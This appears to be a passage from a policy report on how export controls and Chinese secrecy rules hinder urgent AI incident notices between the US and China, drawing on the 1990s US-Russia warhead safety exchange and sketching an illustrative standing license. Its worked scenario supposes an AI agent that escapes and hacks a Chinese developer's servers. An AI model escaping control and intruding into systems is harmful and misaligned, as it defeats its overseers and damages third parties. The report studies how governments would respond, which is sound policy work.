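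As a second step, Bloomfield and colleagues propose a new EAR license exception and a parallel ITAR exemption that would let approved organizations share test material with foreign specialists without applying for each transfer. Possible conditions include screening staff, keeping records and accepting audits. They also suggest limiting the permission to people from low-risk countries, which would presumably exclude China. The agencies would have to extend the permission to cover a Chinese recipient. They would also have to extend it to cover hacking incidents, because the proposal concerns biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear testing.

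The general authorizations that OpenAI requested in 2025 could be faster than an exception with many conditions, but they also concern testing before an incident rather than warning people after one.

In a separate brief, IAPS proposes that BIS run a pilot program to test whether language models can classify goods for export. Using them could speed up licensing without loosening any rule. However, a wrong classification could have serious consequences, and the program would cover goods rather than incident reports.

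### Proposals that leave the law alone

Elmgren and Koh propose a voluntary channel between the United States and China that carries only factual, technical information. The State Department could run the American end with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and China's Foreign Ministry could run the Chinese end with the Cyberspace Administration. Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian agencies because political disputes are especially likely to disrupt military channels. A later IAPS memo recommends a standard text template for serious incidents, which would make notices quicker to write and easier to clear for release.

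In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose adding regular meetings, shared definitions and a joint review after each incident. They model this on an existing forum where the U.S. and Chinese militaries discuss safety at sea. The review could be the hardest part legally, because it would probably require more detail than the original warning.

RAND suggests that the United States avoid technical cooperation and discuss subjects such as risk management and incident reporting. American officials might learn from China's experience, since all three of its AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting. This approach would keep most conversations well outside export controls, but it would do little to help a victim who needs to know how an agent got into its systems.

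MacCarthy and Schonander want regular exchanges between technical experts, and possibly a commitment to contact each other between scheduled meetings when something urgent happens. Neither side would have to make concessions in return for the other's actions. They would keep export controls out of the talks. That makes sense for disputes about chips, but export controls can't be kept out completely, because a technical notice may itself be an export.

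In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) proposes graded sharing within an international network of government AI safety institutes. The institutes would share incident definitions and testing standards by default, and decide case by case whether to share detailed testing methods. They would normally withhold model weights and detailed reports of cyberattacks on leading AI companies, although they might share a less detailed report or give the full one to a trusted ally. Thurnherr's method is useful because it involves assessing what a leak of each kind of information would do. But the network excluded China, so sharing with Beijing would need stricter grades.

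| Proposal | Written for | Would it change export law? | What it would need to cover an incident notice to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomfield and colleagues, guidance | Weapons-related safety tests | No, it would clarify the law | Examples of incident notices |
| Bloomfield and colleagues, exceptions | The same tests, with people from low-risk countries | Yes, both EAR and ITAR | Chinese recipients and hacking incidents |
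| OpenAI, general authorizations | The same kinds of tests by AI companies | Possibly, depending on their form | Warnings to victims after an incident |
| Elmgren and Koh, voluntary channel | US-China notices | No | Permission for restricted details |
| RAND, nontechnical engagement | US-China talks | No | A way to handle technical emergencies |
| MacCarthy and Schonander, expert exchanges | US-China talks | No | Permission for restricted details |
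| Thurnherr, graded sharing | A network without China | No | Stricter grades and export permission |

### Bills in Congress and proposals in China

Most of the relevant bills in Congress in 2026, such as the Remote Access Security Act, would tighten controls. The proposed Deterring American AI Model Theft Act targets people who use American models' answers to copy the models. None of the bills, including the one to speed up licensing, appears to authorize incident notices.

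Witnesses have also pressed Congress to tighten export controls. Bloomberg Law's *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China* (2026) reports that Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, told a House panel in April to "hold the line on export controls and close the loopholes". His main concern was advanced chips, and a narrow permission to share warnings need not conflict with it. But members who want to close loopholes may be reluctant to vote for a new exception.

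Beijing's public proposals concern AI governance and emergency preparation in general. No published Chinese proposal appears to relax the rules on secrecy, data or software flaws for urgent notices to foreigners.

### The nuclear exchange with Russia

In the 1990s the United States changed its nuclear secrecy law so that it could share some weapons data with a former enemy. The joint work on warhead safety that followed was legally separate from this change, though people sometimes associate the two.

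In 1992 Congress allowed the president to publish Restricted Data about the US nuclear stockpile if Russia and other former Soviet states agreed to do the same. Two years later Congress replaced that provision with a power to share data confidentially, according to the legislative notes reproduced by CustomsMobile.

The new power became law on October 5, 1994, and is still in the U.S. Code under the heading *International cooperation*. It lets the president authorize the Energy Department to give another nation Restricted Data for four purposes: accounting for weapons material, accounting for weapons, verifying a treaty, and setting international standards for classifying nuclear data. The president must find that sharing the data will promote both countries' security and pose no unreasonable risk to that security. The two governments also need a formal agreement for cooperation.

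Warhead safety isn't one of the four purposes. In *US nuclear security cooperation with Russia and transparency*, Hafemeister explains that lawmakers wanted to support monitoring of nuclear reductions. He dates the changes to the defense acts for fiscal 1993 and 1994, but the notes in the code place this power in the act of October 1994.

Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin promised in May 1995 to seek the formal agreement "in the shortest possible time", according to the *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1995). The Jamestown Foundation's *Moscow Delays Nuclear Weapons Accords* later reported that Russia had essentially suspended the talks and that the two sides had made no progress on protecting the data. They don't appear to have concluded the agreement afterward, so the new power probably never led to the exchange Congress intended.

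The safety work went ahead under a different document, *Exchange of Technical Information in the Field of Nuclear Warhead Safety* (1994), which the two governments signed that December. It allowed them to exchange only unclassified information. They didn't need an agreement for cooperation because, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains, US law doesn't require one for nuclear information other than Restricted Data.

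### What the safety exchange achieved

Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, collected participants' accounts between 2012 and 2015 in *A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement*. The participants were proud of the work, so they may overstate its success, but they describe some concrete results. In 2000, American specialists explained to the Russians, who were dismantling old weapons, how to use a solvent to remove explosives stuck to other warhead parts. The Russians called the technique a gift. American and Russian laboratories also tested each other's systems for monitoring stored warheads.

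They could discuss such subjects partly because they had learned to separate useful information from secrets. Before a joint nuclear test in 1988, Soviet scientists worried that electrical signals in the measuring cables might reveal sensitive information. The solution was to filter out the high-frequency part of the signal, which was not needed for the measurement. A developer could similarly remove the part of an incident file that explains how an agent hacks but keep the part that shows where it went.

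The laboratories were in contact well before the formal agreement, and by September 1993 they had 40 small projects under way, worth about $500,000 in total. Paul White of Los Alamos recalled that trust grew through repeated meetings and made the later negotiations faster.

The exchange was nevertheless slow. Russian experts first raised problems with dismantling warheads in December 1992, but the first formal workshop on them didn't take place until June 2000. The agreement also didn't override export controls. Russian officials believed the United States had promised them fast computers, but the State and Commerce departments prohibited the transfer, and the dispute strained relations for years. By 2003 funding was falling and the range of permitted subjects was shrinking.

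This precedent offers limited support for a special permission. Congress allowed narrow sharing of very sensitive data with a rival, but the legal power was of little use without a working agreement. The practical results came from unclassified exchanges, which depended on years of contact. An AI incident notice would have to work within hours, so officials and engineers would need to do most of that preparation beforehand.

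### An illustrative standing license

The terms below are illustrative, and neither government has proposed them. In the United States, they would probably take the form of a license exception, which BIS could add to the EAR without a new law. The State Department would need to issue a separate exemption for any military data.

| Term | American permission | Matching Chinese approval |
|---|---|---|
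| Trigger | The sender has reason to believe that its AI system has caused, or may soon cause, serious harm in China | The same for harm in the United States |
| Basic content | Facts, traces and fixes; what a victim needs to protect itself from an unpatched flaw; advice on detecting, treating or destroying a dangerous substance | The same, including details of an unpatched flaw for victims as well as the product's maker |
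| Additional content | An explanation of why a safeguard failed, detailed enough for others to check their own | The same |
| Excluded content | Weights, attack tools, training methods, instructions for making weapons, classified information and Restricted Data | The same technical material, plus state secrets and important data |
| Recipients | A named civilian office; affected companies and hospitals, including listed ones; for additional content, AI developers named in advance | The same kinds of American recipients, with advance approval for any that count as law enforcement bodies |
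| Government check | A copy to BIS when the sender sends the notice; BIS can stop further messages | A copy to a named ministry, with the same power |
| Record | The notice, the recipients and the reasons for sending it, kept for five years | The same |
| Expiry | 30 days for each incident; two years for the whole permission, unless BIS renews it | The same periods |

The trigger is deliberately broad. *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System* suggests more exact thresholds, such as economic losses above $200,000 or a disruption of critical infrastructure lasting more than an hour, with governments reporting within 48 hours. Numerical thresholds are easier to check, but nobody may know in the first hour how much an intrusion will cost, and a near miss might never reach them.

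Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, tested eight criteria on ten incidents, some real and some constructed, and found that such criteria work only if shared definitions and other groundwork are in place. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* adds that the people applying a threshold need the right data, and that definitions are especially weak for loss-of-control risks. A "reason to believe" standard reduces the danger of missing an incident, but a sender could abuse it by calling ordinary technical cooperation an emergency. Audits of the records would discourage this.

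The proposal separates basic from additional content to deal with reciprocity. The United States would allow the basic content whether or not China adopted matching rules, because that content mainly helps victims limit the damage. It would allow the explanation of a failed safeguard only while the Chinese approval was in force. BIS might still reject sharing this explanation, since it can reveal how to build a safeguard. A template prepared in advance could help by having the sender state what the safeguard missed, under what conditions, and how another developer can test for the same weakness, none of which requires describing the agent's training.

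Some terms could come from the warhead agreement. It required each side to mark sensitive passages, limit the number of readers, use the information only for the agreed purpose and get consent before passing it to outsiders. It also barred claims for damage caused by using the information. A similar waiver could reassure a developer that sends an urgent fix it hasn't had time to test on the victim's servers. The waiver would need an agreement between the governments, because BIS can't waive a Chinese company's right to sue.

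Suppose the escaped agent has entered the servers of Zhipu, the listed Chinese AI developer. Under the illustrative permission, the American developer could send Zhipu its unpublished repair instructions the same night, copying BIS, without applying for a license. Zhipu still wouldn't receive the agent's weights or attack tools. The permission would extend the idea behind the existing exception for warning Huawei about flaws.

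In the reverse case, the three agencies that issued China's rules on software flaws would have to amend them before a Chinese laboratory could tell an American hospital, and not just the product's maker, about the unpatched flaw that the laboratory's agent had used. The rules currently contain no procedure for approving an exception. The Cyberspace Administration could probably leave the controls on important data unchanged if the laboratory removed such data from the notice.

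BIS would also have to decide whether an is-informed letter suspends the permission. If it does, a letter like the one Anthropic received in June could stop a developer from sending warnings during an incident, but if it doesn't, the government loses a quick way to stop a dangerous disclosure. As one compromise, a letter could immediately suspend permission to share the additional content, while developers could still share the basic content unless BIS expressly prohibits it.
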